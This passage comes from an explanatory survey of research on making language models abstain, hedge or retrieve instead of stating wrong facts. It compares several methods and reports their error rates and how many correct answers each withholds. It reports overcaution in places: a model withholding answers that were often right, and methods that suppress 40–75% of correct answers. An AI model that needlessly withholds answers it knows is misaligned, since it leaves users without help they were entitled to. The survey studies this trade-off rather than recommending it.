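The check also handles disputes poorly, because it never shows the user both answers. If a model gave 1912 in 70% of its answers and 1913 in 30%, its two answers would differ 42% of the time, and the system would abstain. Otherwise it would state one year without a caveat, and in 9% of all attempts that year would be 1913.

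### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose open-rubric evaluation, in which each question states how the grader will score errors and abstentions. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, as students do in exams.

In their experiment, stating a penalty of 1 improved all four models' scores under that penalty, even without the consistency check. Grok 4 rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5 from 0.05 to 0.18. Telling the models to make their best guess had little effect on three of them but raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 37% to 46%, so the model had been withholding answers that were often right. Similarly, GPT-5-mini, which normally abstains a lot, became more accurate than o4-mini when both were told to guess.

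Open rubrics, which state the scoring, also removed the conflict between the check and accuracy. With these rubrics, the models did better with the check at all four penalties, including zero. The result at zero is partly due to a change in procedure, because at that penalty the check chose the better of two answers instead of abstaining.

None of the models became cautious enough when the penalty for wrong answers was high. Without the check, all four scored below zero at stated penalties of both 3 and 9. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty, which makes these tests less like ordinary conversation. Their scoring also has only three categories, right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and a reply such as "most sources give 1912, but some give 1913" doesn't clearly fit any of them.

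### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. According to Kalai and colleagues, who cite the December 2025 version, it ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Any penalty above zero for wrong answers satisfies that ranking, so a model that answered at 2% confidence and one that answered only at 99% could both be following it.

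Anthropic asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. This covers how a reply should sound, but doesn't by itself determine how sure the model should be before answering. The company's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), a report on the model's tests, comes closer to a numerical rule. It uses a net score that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, so guessing is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 50%.

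No single threshold would suit every question. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of a lift. For the lift, the direction of the error also matters, because overestimating the limit is more dangerous than underestimating it.

### Learning from mistaken predictions

Methods for making a model abstain differ mainly in the signal that triggers abstention. In the earliest example here, *I Don't Know*, Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024) added an "I don't know" token to a base model's vocabulary and continued training on about a billion tokens of ordinary text. The method uses the model's mistakes in predicting that text as its signal, so it needs no questions or answer keys.

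In ordinary training, the target is the token that really came next. In the modified version, if the model's favourite token was wrong, part of the target moved to the new token. The share that moved was

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{p(\text{actual token})}{p(\text{favourite token})}\right).$$

Suppose the next token in a document is 1912, but the model gives 1913 a probability of 60% and 1912 only 15%. Then $\lambda$ is 0.375, so the target becomes 62.5% for 1912 and 37.5% for "I don't know". Because of the factor of one half, the real next token always keeps at least half of the target. If the model already gave the real next token the highest probability, $\lambda$ is zero, and an extra penalty discourages any probability on "I don't know".

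On PopQA, the tuned version of Mistral 7B and the original model with a simple confidence threshold each answered about 205 of every 1,000 questions correctly, but the tuned version made about 57 errors and the original about 113. The method failed on models with 70 million and 160 million parameters, which stopped giving many of the answers they had learned.

The formula counts disagreement among sources as an error by the model. In case B, a model that has learned the proportions correctly prefers 1912, so each of the 300 documents that give 1913 counts as a failed prediction, and about 29% of its target moves to "I don't know". Training therefore replaces part of the minority claim with an admission of ignorance, even though the model has learned what the documents contain.

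### Learning from an answer key

The usual method compares a model's answers with a key. In *ConfQA* (2025), researchers at Meta asked Llama 3.1 70B simple questions based on DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia. They then fine-tuned the model on 3,000 examples, each pairing a question with the right answer if the model had given it, and with "I am unsure about the answer" otherwise. They also added an instruction to answer only if confident.

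The instruction and the training worked much better together than separately. On SimpleQA, the original model gave wrong answers to 35.9% of questions. The instruction alone reduced this to 35.2% and the training alone to 26.8%, but the combination reduced it to 2.1%. The training apparently taught the model to follow an instruction that had little effect before.

The combined version answered only 7% of SimpleQA questions and got about 70% of those right. That accuracy is enough to score above zero with a penalty of 1 but not with a penalty of 3. On CRAG, whose questions are less obscure, it answered 44% and got 90% of those right. The researchers also tried an earlier method, which trains the model to give an answer only if it is both right and consistent. The resulting model made almost no errors on SimpleQA, but it answered fewer than 1% of the questions.

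### Learning from the model's own confidence

A model's probabilities for its own answers might replace answer keys, which are expensive to produce. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) tested this idea in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, using six Llama and Qwen3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

1. Each model answered 700 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA.
2. The researchers calculated its confidence in each answer as the average logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the answer's tokens.
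3. They sorted the questions by confidence and chose a cut-off.
4. They fine-tuned the model to reply "I'm not sure" below the cut-off and to repeat its own answer above it.

They then tested the models on 700 questions about different people and things. For comparison, they trained a second version of each model with an answer key. Among the questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered, the error rate fell from 44.5% to 16.4% with the confidence signal and to 14.9% with the key. The researchers found no statistically detectable difference between the two methods for any of the six models. The study may have been too small to detect one, because each version had only one training run and the two versions answered only roughly the same share of questions.

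The models achieved their reliability by answering only a small share of questions, from 8% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 38% for Llama 3.1 8B. Because the method trains a model to repeat its confident answers, including the wrong ones, it can't remove errors such as "Chicago" for Barack Obama's birthplace, to which a model may assign as much probability as to a right answer.

Asaria and colleagues report confident errors on 36% of all test questions. The models in their main comparison answered so few questions that their errors made up at most about 7% of the test, so the 36% figure can't describe them. It presumably refers to a setting in which a model answers far more often.

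### Changing the model or checking its answers

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compares two ways of using an answer key with Qwen3-14B. The first was reinforcement learning, in which the model generated eight responses to a question and received a reward for each. At a requested threshold $t$, a right answer earned $1-t$, a wrong answer lost $t$, and an abstention earned nothing. These rewards are the scoring rule from the start of this section, multiplied by $1-t$.

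The second approach left the model's answers unchanged and trained a separate copy of the model, the selector, to predict whether an answer was right. The selector learned from 8,000 pairs of questions and candidate answers. The system showed an answer only if the selector's estimate was above the threshold. A simpler filter used the original model's estimate of whether its answer was true, adjusted using 500 questions.

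These are the results on TriviaQA, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%, neither of which the reinforcement learning had used.

| Method | Questions answered | Errors among answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Best version with reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 |
| Original model's estimate as a filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
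| Separate selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | none | 0 |

The selector answered more questions than the filter and got fewer of them wrong. At the higher threshold, the filter was almost useless, releasing answers to only two of 2,000 questions.

The results for reinforcement learning were inconclusive because they varied greatly between training runs. One difficulty is that the procedure compares each response with the average of the other seven. Suppose all eight responses are answers and two are right. At a threshold of 65%, a right answer earns 0.35 and a wrong one loses 0.65. At 85%, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. In both cases, a right answer scores about 0.86 more than the average of the others, so the threshold doesn't affect what the model learns. It matters only when at least one of the eight responses is an abstention.

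The training also used only 504 questions for each version, and other researchers have reported success with different procedures. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general.

The selector's advantage did not fully carry over to NQ-Open, a second set of questions. It answered 9.5% of them, got 43.0% of those wrong and scored −0.012, slightly worse than always abstaining. Some of these errors came from the grading, which required an exact match with a listed answer. A reviewer working from labels proposed by ChatGPT checked 150 responses to the two sets and found 40 correct ones that the automatic grader had marked wrong. Correcting these grades brought the NQ-Open score closer to zero but not above it.

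### How many right answers the methods withhold

The table uses published rates to compare the number of right and wrong answers per 100 questions with and without each method. The figures in the last two rows are approximate, and those for Llama 3.1 8B assume that the original model answered every question.

| Method | Model and test | Right, without | Right, with | Wrong, without | Wrong, with |
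|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" token | Mistral 7B, PopQA | 35.5 | 20.5 | 64.5 | 5.7 |
| Answer key and instruction | Llama 3.1 70B, SimpleQA | 20.0 | 4.9 | 35.9 | 2.1 |
| Model's own confidence | Llama 3.1 8B, PopQA and TriviaQA | 55.5 | 31.8 | 44.5 | 6.2 |
| Separate selector | Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | 45.3 | 26.4 | 34.1 | 4.5 |

All four methods removed most errors but also withheld between 40% and 75% of the right answers. Each improved the model's score when the penalty was 1, but the score would fall below zero at these settings if the penalty were 9. A developer would then need a stricter cut-off, which would withhold even more right answers. Nguyen and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off when they amplified the internal components that promote abstention.

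The models, questions and graders differ, so the table doesn't show which method works best. It includes only answers and abstentions because none of these methods gives the model a third option for disputed questions.

### Looking up the corpus itself

All these methods use a model's behaviour to estimate what it has learned. If the training corpus is public, a system can instead count how often something is mentioned in it. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for OLMo 2, whose corpus contains about 4 trillion tokens. An index called Infini-gram returns each count within milliseconds.

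The system uses the counts to decide when to retrieve documents from Wikipedia.

1. A small language model picks out the names in the user's question, and the system counts how often each appears in the corpus. If the average is below 1,000, the system retrieves documents before the main model starts to answer.
2. After each sentence of the answer, the small model extracts its claims in the form of a subject, a relation and an object, such as a film, "directed by" and a person.
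3. The system counts how often the subject and object appear within 1,000 tokens of each other. It ignores the relation, because texts express relations in many different words.
4. If they never appear together, the system searches for the subject and relation, and the model rewrites the sentence with the results in its prompt.

In one example, a model named Mario Camerini as the director of a film he hadn't directed. Its token probabilities showed little uncertainty at his name, but the system detected the error because he and the film never appeared together in the corpus.

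Min and colleagues tested the system on two sets of questions that require several facts, such as where the director of a certain film was born. The table shows the share of exactly right answers on one of these sets, 2WikiMultihopQA.

| OLMo 2 model | No retrieval | Best competing retrieval method | QuCo-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 20.1% | 25.3% | 32.7% |
| 13 billion parameters | 28.5% | 29.7% | 41.7% |
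| 32 billion parameters | 33.3% | 37.4% | 46.8% |

On the other set, HotpotQA, the improvements over the best competing method were 5 to 11 percentage points. Many of the competing methods used the model's token probabilities or other internal signals to decide when to retrieve. The counts from OLMo 2's corpus also helped models whose training data is secret, probably because large collections of web text overlap. GPT-5-chat's results rose by 8.7 and 5.5 points on the two sets.

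QuCo-RAG searches when it detects uncertainty, rather than withholding an answer. Even with these searches, the largest model in the table was still wrong more than half the time. A developer could use the same counts to make a model say "I don't know" when a search finds nothing, but the published results don't show how many correct answers this would withhold.

Three of the four bridges show limits in the counting rules. In case C, the one document that gives 1912 is enough to pass the test in step 3, so the system depends on step 1 to detect that the bridge is obscure. Step 1 uses an average, which a famous name can distort. If the corpus mentions the bridge three times and its architect 50,000 times, the average is about 25,000 and no search takes place. In case D, the system will usually detect that the bridge and the invented year never appear together, but the year will pass if a document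 mentions both for some other reason. In case B, both 1912 and 1913 pass, so the system accepts whichever year the model writes.

The system could make more use of the index in case B. If a chatbot named both years as candidates, the system could count how often each appears alongside the bridge and find something like 700 and 300. These would still be counts of words appearing together, which don't show how many documents make the claim. Kandpal and colleagues found that only about a third of such matches contained enough information to answer the question.

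### Documents that disagree in the prompt

A chatbot that retrieves documents can compare them directly. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models acknowledge disagreement among documents in the prompt. The method uses a language model to split a reply into claims and judge whether each document supports each claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and another contradicts it.

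The method produces two scores, and lower is better for both. The first is the share of claims in conflict. The second is the average share of contradicting documents among those that support or contradict a claim.

Suppose a prompt contains ten documents about the bridge, seven giving 1912 as its opening year and three giving 1913. The claim "the bridge opened in 1912" is in conflict, with 30% of the documents against it. The claim "most sources give 1912, but some give 1913" should not be, because the method counts a document as support even if it backs only part of a claim. The method was 93% accurate at detecting whether a claim was in conflict on 2,293 test cases.

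The researchers then gave three models contradictory web pages on 100 contentious subjects and asked for a three-paragraph report on each subject. They compared a plain request, a short instruction to hedge, and a detailed one that told the models to attribute information and point out conflicts. The table shows the share of claims in conflict.

| Model | Plain request | Short instruction | Detailed instruction |
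|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

About half of the claims contradicted at least one document in the prompt, and instructions made almost no difference. But the measure may penalize reports that describe a disagreement accurately. If a report attributes one date to the guidebook and another to the newspaper, the method may split it into two claims, each of which conflicts with some of the documents. Liu and colleagues think this could explain why the detailed instruction did no better than the short one. The true share of overconfident claims is therefore probably below half, though the table doesn't show how far below.

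Telling a model about conflicts can also improve its answers. On TruthfulQA, a model first answered with ten web documents in its prompt, then answered again after researchers told it which of its claims were in conflict. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, while an instruction to consider the evidence carefully raised it only to 86.8%. Among the questions with a conflict, the model corrected 74% of its wrong answers and changed 3% of its right answers to wrong ones. Three other models gained less, between about 1 and 2.5 percentage points.

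The method gives every document the same weight, so copies can skew its results. In one case, a model had correctly answered that Singapore bans the import and sale of chewing gum but not chewing it. Several official-looking pages in the prompt contradicted this, and the model switched to the wrong answer after it was informed of the conflict. With another model, first asking for ratings of the documents' trustworthiness raised accuracy by only 0.16 points.

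### Presenting a dispute from memory

Without documents in the prompt, a chatbot has to recall both sides of a dispute and recognize that they are competing accounts. Pan and colleagues found that models can sometimes do this already. Asking for several answers with probabilities can also bring out alternatives that a single reply leaves out. But neither result comes from a method that distinguishes disputes from poor recall.

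The abstention methods could make disputes harder to report. If an answer key lists only 1912, training on it teaches a model to write "1912" or "I don't know", depending on which year it gave before. To teach a model to report the dispute, developers would need examples whose key lists both years and how well each is supported. They would also need examples like case C, with a key that marks a claim of disagreement as wrong. Otherwise a model could score well by writing "sources differ" whenever it was unsure.

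Researchers could also adapt ConflictScore to a model's memory by replacing the retrieved documents with passages sampled from its base model. In case B, about seven in ten sampled passages might give 1912 and the rest 1913, and the chatbot could check its draft reply against them. But a base model that has only partly learned the date in case C might produce the same mixture, and the chatbot would then report a dispute that doesn't exist.
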